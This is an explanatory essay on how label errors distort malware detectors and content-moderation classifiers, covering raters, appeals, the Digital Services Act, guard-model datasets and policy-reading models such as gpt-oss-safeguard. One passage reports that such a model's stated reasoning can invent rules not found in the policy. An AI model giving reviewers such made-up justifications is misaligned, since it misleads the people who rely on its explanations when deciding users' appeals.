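Dorner and Hardt list three exceptions in which several labels per item may be better: when unlabelled items are expensive, when the exact error rate matters more than the ranking, and when the label errors favour the worse classifier. The last can easily happen with malware. Suppose detectors A and B both flag 8,550 of the 9,000 files correctly labelled "malicious", and both raise 500 false alarms. A also flags 950 of the 1,000 malicious files wrongly labelled "benign", while B flags none of them. Measured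 against the recorded labels, A makes 1,900 mistakes and B makes 950, but A actually makes 1,000 and B makes 1,950. Extra labels from the same antivirus engines would not correct this.

Setting a threshold depends on the exact error rates, so the theorem doesn't settle how to label data for that purpose. Suppose raters make random errors on 5% of items, and 1% of items are malicious. A perfect detector would have a measured recall of 16% with one label per item, and 58% with the majority label from three raters. Labelling more items in the same way would make the 16% estimate more precise, but no closer to the true recall of 100%. The team can correct the estimate if it knows the raters' error rate. Otherwise, it needs better labels.

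The theorem also compares overall accuracy, which is a poor guide for rare events. When the errors are random, a team can still use one label per item to choose between detectors. To set the threshold, it should take the most care in labeling the items that the chosen detector flags.

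## Labels in content moderation, from policy to appeal

A moderation label records whether a post breaks a platform's rules, so its accuracy depends on both the rules and the people who apply them. Suppose a platform bans "attacks on people because of their sex", and a woman posts "Men are useless with money, mine especially." Raters, a classifier and perhaps a complaints reviewer will each treat the post as either an attack or a joke. A mistake at any of these steps can also change the decision on thousands of similar posts.

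### From a policy to a recorded label

The platform first turns its policy into detailed guidelines for raters. If the guidelines define any negative generalisation about men or women as an attack, raters will agree easily on the woman's post, but they will also label many harmless jokes as attacks, which harms the people who post them. If the guidelines leave out insults disguised as dating advice, the harm falls on the people those insults target.

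Very few computer-science papers on hate speech give the definition they use, according to *From Specialization to Generalization* (Edman, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026). A company that trains a classifier on data from a paper that gives no definition adopts the researchers' labeling policy without knowing exactly what it is.

Raters then apply the guidelines, and they can make careless mistakes, misread the post or misunderstand the rule. In *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) distinguish some of these problems by measuring agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa and by comparing the labels with a "golden set" of posts that highly trained specialists have labelled and reviewed.

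A low kappa suggests that the policy is vague or that the raters' training has failed. If kappa is high but the labels often differ from the golden set, the raters probably share a misunderstanding, and retraining them on that part of the policy might correct it.

The golden set records how specialists read the policy, so scoring raters against it can't reveal the specialists' mistakes. If the specialists read the rule about jokes too strictly, raters who read it the same way will get a perfect score. Pinterest attaches every label to a fixed version of the policy, so later users can at least see which rules the specialists were applying.

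Because specialists have little time, Pinterest also uses a program to find posts unlike those already in the golden set. Pinterest measures coverage by sorting content into 256 groups based on images and counting how many groups the set includes. This should help the set cover unfamiliar kinds of pictures, but a new insult in the caption of a familiar kind of picture could easily fall into a group that already counts as covered.

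If two raters call a post an attack and one calls it a joke, a majority vote records "attack". Labels chosen this way regularly exclude the judgments of people whose views are usually in the minority.

### Months to produce a few thousand labels

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, describe how long expert labels take at Meta:

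1. Policy makers label a few hundred representative examples to set the standard.
2. Policy teams train expert reviewers, which typically takes about two months.
3. The reviewers start producing labels, at a rate of a few hundred a week.
4. The labels often go through several rounds of feedback and correction, each of which adds several weeks.

Producing 3,000 labels at 300 a week takes ten weeks. Two months of training and two three-week correction rounds bring the total to almost six months. Liu and colleagues report that going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and increases labelling costs at least tenfold. Until the new labels are ready, the old classifier's mistakes continue to affect users.

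The team used reinforcement learning to try to get more from fewer labels. A language model produces several answers for each post, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Models trained this way on a few hundred examples often matched or beat models given ordinary fine-tuning on tens of thousands.

The researchers then tried to reduce the training set further. They asked a model about each of 677 posts six times and picked out the 61 on which its answers varied. Training on those 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for all 677, so the other posts seem to have added little. Removing only the posts the model always got wrong lowered F1 from 0.87 to 0.86, a difference within the margin of error, which doesn't fit the researchers' statement that removing them improves performance. The published sizes of the three groups (always right, always wrong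 and varied) add up to 703 instead of 677.

Some posts that the model always gets "wrong" may have wrong labels. These labels probably do limited harm in reinforcement learning, because it compares the model's answers to the same post. If every answer gets the same mark for its verdict, the label has little effect on training. A wrong label on a borderline post does more harm because it rewards some of the model's answers over others. In a training set of 61 posts, each label is 1.6% of the data.

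### Setting the removal threshold

The platform removes posts that score above a threshold, which engineers choose by testing the classifier on a separate set of labelled posts. If that set contains many jokes wrongly labelled "attack", the engineers may set the threshold too low, causing the platform to remove more jokes.

Liu and colleagues found that when language models reason before they answer, the reasoning often reveals the conclusion before the model produces its score, so scores bunch near 0% and 100%. A contested post can therefore score 99%, and the platform would have no reason to ask a person to review it.

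On one of Meta's tasks, the model caught only 5% of violations at the threshold where 90% of its flags were correct. A revised prompt had the model give a first decision, answer specific questions about the evidence, and then decide again. Using the scores from the second decision, the model caught 59% of violations at the same precision. On another task, averaging the scores from four runs raised the share caught at that precision by about 5 points, and more runs brought no further gain.

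### Who appeals

If the platform removes the woman's post, she loses her audience at once and has to decide whether an appeal is worth the effort. People who see a harmful post that the platform left up have less reason to complain, and many never learn that they can.

Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them harmless, and leaves up 1,000 that break its rules. The complaint rates in the table are made up.

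| Decision | Posts | Complaint rate | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly removed | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Rightly removed | 9,000 | 5% | 450 |
| Wrongly left up | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |

Even if reviewers decide every complaint correctly, they reverse 200 wrongful removals and only 10 misses. Although the classifier made equal numbers of both mistakes, training on these corrections would mainly teach it to remove fewer posts. That would help people who post jokes at the expense of people who receive abuse.

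The other 800 wrongful removals remain in the records as violations. If the platform trains its classifier on those records, the classifier learns to repeat its own mistakes. These errors are probably systematic, because some users are less likely to appeal than others. For example, people who don't read the language of the removal notice may rarely challenge it, so wrong labels on their posts would stay in the records longest.

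### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied to most online services since February 2024. Article 20 requires online platforms, except small ones, to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a moderation decision. People who reported a post that the platform then left up can also complain. Platforms can't fully automate decisions on complaints and must have qualified staff supervise them.

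Article 15 requires public reports at least once a year on the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. Platforms must also report how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break down the accuracy figures by language.

The Act doesn't specify how to decide whether a moderation decision was wrong. In the example above, the platform reversed 200 of its 10,000 removals, or 2%. Those 200 were 31% of the 650 removals that users appealed. An expert audit of all the removals would find that 10% were wrong. A low reversal rate could therefore mean that the classifier is accurate, that few people appeal, or that reviewers reject good appeals. None of these percentages includes posts wrongly left up.

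In January 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that the company had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes. That would be hundreds of thousands of mistakes a day. Meta responded by requiring more confidence before removing content and by waiting for user reports before acting on less serious violations.

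A wrongful decision can be very harmful if the accusation is serious. BBC News reported in July 2025 that Meta had wrongly accused Instagram users of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation and banned them. Meta restored three people's accounts after journalists raised their cases. When corrections come through the press, the platform learns about the cases journalists choose, which are an even less representative sample than appeals.

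### How past decisions distort new labels

When moderation relies more on user reports, it also matters more which posts people review. Suppose two political groups each publish 100,000 posts, and 1% of each group's posts break the rules. Opponents of the first group organise to report 20,000 of its posts, while ordinary users report 2,000 of the second group's. If both sets of reports are no better than random picks, reviewers who make no mistakes will find 200 violations in the first group's posts and 20 in the second's.

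If the platform treats all unreviewed posts as harmless, its data will show a violation rate of 0.2% for the first group and 0.02% for the second. A classifier could learn to treat the first group's vocabulary as ten times as suspicious as the second's, although every human label is correct. Members of the first group would then have more harmless posts removed, and people attacked by the second group would get less protection.

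The platform can avoid part of this by training only on posts that people have reviewed and by adding a random sample that doesn't depend on reports. The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to warn people who frequently submit plainly unfounded reports, then temporarily stop processing their reports. The rule doesn't cover a campaign that reports real violations but only by one side, though such a campaign can skew the data just as badly.

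The classifier creates a similar loop. If reviewers see only posts that score above 50%, they won't catch a harmful post that scores 10%. If that post is then recorded as harmless, the mistake becomes a training label, and the next classifier will give similar posts even lower scores. Missed malware enters a "benign" training set in much the same way.

A policy change can make many old labels wrong at once. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. A policy change altered the labels on 10,000 of the posts (20%). If a platform made the same change but kept its old labels, 20% of them would be wrong even if its raters had made no mistakes. The researchers assembled the set to study policy changes, so this share may not be typical.

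The new errors are systematic because they fall on the kinds of post the policy change targeted. Suppose the platform has 100,000 old labels and adds 3,000 new ones, and a fifth of each set concerns posts affected by the change. If the new rule bans all of these posts, the training data contains 20,000 wrong labels for them and only 600 right ones. A classifier that cannot tell the posts apart will then give each of them a score of about 3% for breaking the rule.

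Engineers should therefore remove or relabel the affected examples before they retrain. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) notes that relabelling old data is often impractical. Removing it takes less work, but leaves the classifier with only the new examples until experts can produce more.

### Sending contested posts to people

Platforms can also send difficult posts to human reviewers before acting. Suppose 20,000 of 1,000,000 posts (2%) are contested. On HateXplain, classifiers matched the majority label on about 58% of posts with a split vote. At that accuracy, automatic decisions would differ from the majority label on 8,400 of the 20,000 posts. Having a person review each of the 20,000 would take about 670 hours at two minutes per post.

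The reviews might not reduce the 8,400 at all. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the population is divided 60–40 on every contested post. A recorded 2–1 vote then matches the larger side 60% of the time, and so does one new reviewer. The reviewer agrees with the recorded vote if both take the larger side or both take the smaller one:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

Single reviewers would therefore differ from the recorded majority on 9,600 posts, which is more than the classifier did.

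The view of the whole population is a fairer standard. The table shows how often panels of different sizes would disagree with it, assuming a separate random panel for each post.

| Reviewers per post | Total reviews | Decisions against the population's majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 60,000 | about 7,000 |
| 11 | 220,000 | about 4,900 |

Human review is much more useful if the disagreement comes from missing information. A reviewer who can see the conversation may discover that a threat is a quotation from a film, or that the author is repeating an insult to condemn it. Reviewers can also correct slips and check whether an exception applies, such as one for news reporting. Suppose half of the 20,000 posts are contested only because the original raters lacked context, and reviewers with that context decide 95% of them correctly. The reviewers would make 500 mistakes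 on those 10,000 posts, compared with 4,200 at 58% accuracy.

For the other 10,000, the reviewers understand the post but disagree about what should be allowed. Only the platform's policy staff can settle that, by writing a rule on jokes about men and money. Until they do, the woman's result depends on which reviewer she gets.

Tian and colleagues found that language models moderated adult content about as well as a single non-expert, but not as well as a specialist. Sending a post from such a model to a non-expert reviewer may therefore add cost without improving the decision.

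Platforms also don't know in advance which posts are contested. Suppose a program finds 70% of the contested posts but also flags 3% of the clear ones. It sends reviewers 43,400 posts, of which 14,000 are contested and 29,400 are clear. The 6,000 contested posts it missed still get automatic decisions, and at 58% accuracy about 2,500 of those are wrong. Reviewers have to read more abuse and spend two-thirds of their time on clear posts, though the classifier will have plainly misjudged some of those. A platform with fewer reviewers could start with the posts where a mistake in either direction would do the most harm, such as possible threats.

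### Merging data for guard models

Developers of guard models often combine datasets labelled under different policies. Edman and colleagues, for example, combined 36 English hate speech datasets into a training set of 649,761 examples. They kept each dataset's labels and turned them into questions, such as whether a text should be classified as "hateful". Their sample question doesn't define "hateful", so it can require different answers for similar posts from different datasets.

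When identical texts had conflicting labels, they deleted both copies if these came from the same dataset. If the copies came from different datasets and one was labelled hateful or offensive, they kept that one. This favours removing posts over leaving them up, but it affected only 75 examples. The larger conflict is between posts that are similar but not identical, which a search for duplicates does not find.

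The model trained on the merged datasets still beat models trained on the individual datasets in 14 of 17 tasks, with an average score of 70.3 compared with 68.0. On HateXplain the gain was only 0.4 points. The test posts came from datasets that were also in the training mix, so the model could learn how each dataset was labelled, and the results don't show how it would perform under a platform's own definition.

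In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such conflicts by relabelling 32,460 conversations from nine safety datasets. They defined 15 categories of harm. Three language models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then labelled each conversation as safe or unsafe and named any categories it violated. The researchers accepted the answer if all three models agreed exactly, which happened for 20,133 conversations, or 62%. Human annotators decided the other 12,327.

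The resulting dataset, GuardZoo, is more consistent, but Mo and colleagues are too generous in calling it "human-annotated". They describe an entrance exam and daily spot checks for the annotators, but no human check of the labels on which the models agreed.

As with antivirus engines, the value of this agreement depends on whether the models make mistakes independently. Suppose each model is wrong about whether a conversation is safe 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three models are wrong on 0.1% of conversations, and about 28 of the 20,133 accepted labels would be wrong. If half of each model's errors are shared by all three, about 1,200 would be wrong. The models would also agree more often, so the labels would look more reliable.

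Using models from three companies should help, but the companies may have trained them on similar text and safety rules. If all three models label some form of coded abuse harmless, no person reviews it. Annotators could estimate the error rate by relabelling a random 400 of the accepted conversations without seeing the models' answers. If 1,200 of the accepted labels were wrong, the sample would show an error rate of about 6%, give or take 2 points. Relabelling 400 conversations would add little work for a team that has already reviewed 12,327.

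Mo and colleagues' tests also show how much a guard model's score depends on definitions. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 was 70.0% accurate at telling safe from unsafe content before fine-tuning on GuardZoo and 88.2% accurate afterwards. Its average F1 over the 15 categories rose from 3.9% to 68.8%. The initial F1 was probably low largely because the model had learned different categories, not because it failed to notice harm.

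The fine-tuned model's category score fell to 28.9% on conversations from two datasets held out of training, even though the researchers had relabelled those datasets with the same method and categories. Openly conflicting definitions therefore can't be the main explanation. The conversations may differ from those used in training, and the labelling may still be inconsistent in ways that the definitions don't reveal.

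### Letting one model correct the labels

In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) used a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to review the labels for a commercial guard model. They found that many public labels depended on keywords and ignored context. They asked Gemini to explain its reasoning on each example and propose a label of "passed" or "failed", then checked samples of the proposed changes by hand.

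Gemini's output conflicted with 20.9% of the text labels. The model changed 9,738 from "failed" to "passed" and only 341 the other way. This pattern fits keyword labels, which would mark harmless uses of a slur as violations, but it would also appear if Gemini were more lenient than the original raters. If 10% of the changes to "passed" were wrong, the process would correct about 8,800 labels and wrongly pass about 970 violations, probably concentrated in the kinds of abuse that Gemini misses.

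For images, the team changed labels only from "passed" to "failed". It made 1,353 such changes and kept every original "failed" label, although Gemini's label differed for 2,104 of them. This reduces the risk of missing harmful images but leaves in place any false alarms, which affect people who share harmless images.

Avinash and colleagues then turned the texts into speech and gave each recording the label of its text, so an error in a text label appears twice in the dataset. They used audio because tone of voice can matter, and the speech program varied the speakers' emotions. But a sentence that reads as harmless keeps its "passed" label even if the recording sounds threatening.

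The relabelling also covered the test data, since the reported number of texts equals the training and test sets combined. A guard model that learned Gemini's mistakes would therefore be marked correct for repeating them. Earlier tests of LeanGuard found that random label flips did little harm, but they don't show that errors from a single labelling model would do as little. A test set labelled by people who can't see Gemini's proposed labels would be a much better check.

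### Classifiers that read the policy

Some recent classifiers take the written policy as input along with the post, instead of inferring the rule from labelled examples. The platform can therefore change the rule without retraining the classifier.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two moderation models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. A developer supplies a policy and some content, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. OpenAI developed the approach for an internal tool, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched correct judgements from human experts. Labels therefore still shape how the model interprets a rule, even though developers can change the rule.

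A classifier that reads the policy avoids the most direct harm from outdated labels. If the platform decides to allow jokes about men and money, it can add a sentence to the policy, and the woman's post may pass the same day. The classifier hasn't been trained on thousands of old labels for that rule that conflict with the change.

Using a language model doesn't make a vague policy clearer. If it's unclear whether "attacks on people because of their sex" includes a joke, the model still has to apply one reading, possibly to millions of posts. This could be more consistent than relying on many human raters, but a mistaken reading would affect all of them. Lu and colleagues also point out that a language model's verdict can change with the wording of the prompt, or even when it gets the same prompt twice, so two users could get different decisions for identical posts.

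OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives results from a test in which the models applied several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expert labels under every policy.

| Model | Correct under every policy |
|---|---|
| Internal tool | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion parameters | 46.3% |
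| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| Original gpt-oss, 120 billion parameters | 32.5% |

These scores look low partly because the test is strict. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy. The gap between the two 120-billion-parameter models suggests that the extra training helped considerably. But the scores don't distinguish a model's mistakes from reasonable readings that the experts did not share.

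OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better on complex risks than a model that reads the policy. Policy-reading models are also slow and expensive. In some of OpenAI's product launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of all computing. The company therefore uses small, fast classifiers in some areas to select content for the reasoning model. Those classifiers learned from labels, and the reasoning model never receives the violations they miss. If the classifiers catch 95% of violations and the reasoning model catches 90% of those it receives, the system catches 85.5% of all violations.

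The model's reasoning could help a person review an appeal, but it isn't a reliable explanation. OpenAI warns that it can contain invented content, including rules not in the policy, so a reviewer who copies it into a reply to the woman might cite a rule that doesn't exist.

Smaller models can also work with changing policies. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes one with 3 billion parameters that answers a yes-or-no question about a post. It still needed labeled training data, and its developers collected or generated about 54.1 million samples. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), researchers used this model to apply the social network Bluesky's policy by asking ten questions, one for each type of harm. They labeled each post with the highest-scoring type, or "safe" if no score reached 50%. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that can choose only from the categories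 in the policy it receives, so it cannot apply one that the operator has switched off.

Lu and colleagues' system, CaseLaw, uses past decisions instead of a written rule. It summarises a new post, finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000, and takes a vote of their current labels. Each past post has its own similarity threshold, and its label counts only if the new post meets that threshold. If no label counts, the system sends the new post to a person. To change the policy, staff edit the library's labels and thresholds.

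This avoids retraining, but staff still have to relabel posts. If a policy change affected a fifth of the library, they would have to correct 8,000 labels, and any they missed would still reflect the old rule and influence new decisions. The system also refers posts for human review mainly because they are unfamiliar, not contested. It automatically decides on a new post whose closest matches split 9–7, although such a narrow vote could be a useful sign that a person should review it.

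A platform needs labels made under the new policy to find out whether the change worked, whichever system it uses. With 300 test posts and a true accuracy of 90%, it can estimate that accuracy to within about 3.4 points. Meta's policy makers already label a few hundred examples at the start of a project. A platform that does this should keep some of the examples out of the prompt, the training data and the case library, so that it can test the system on posts that weren't used to set it up.
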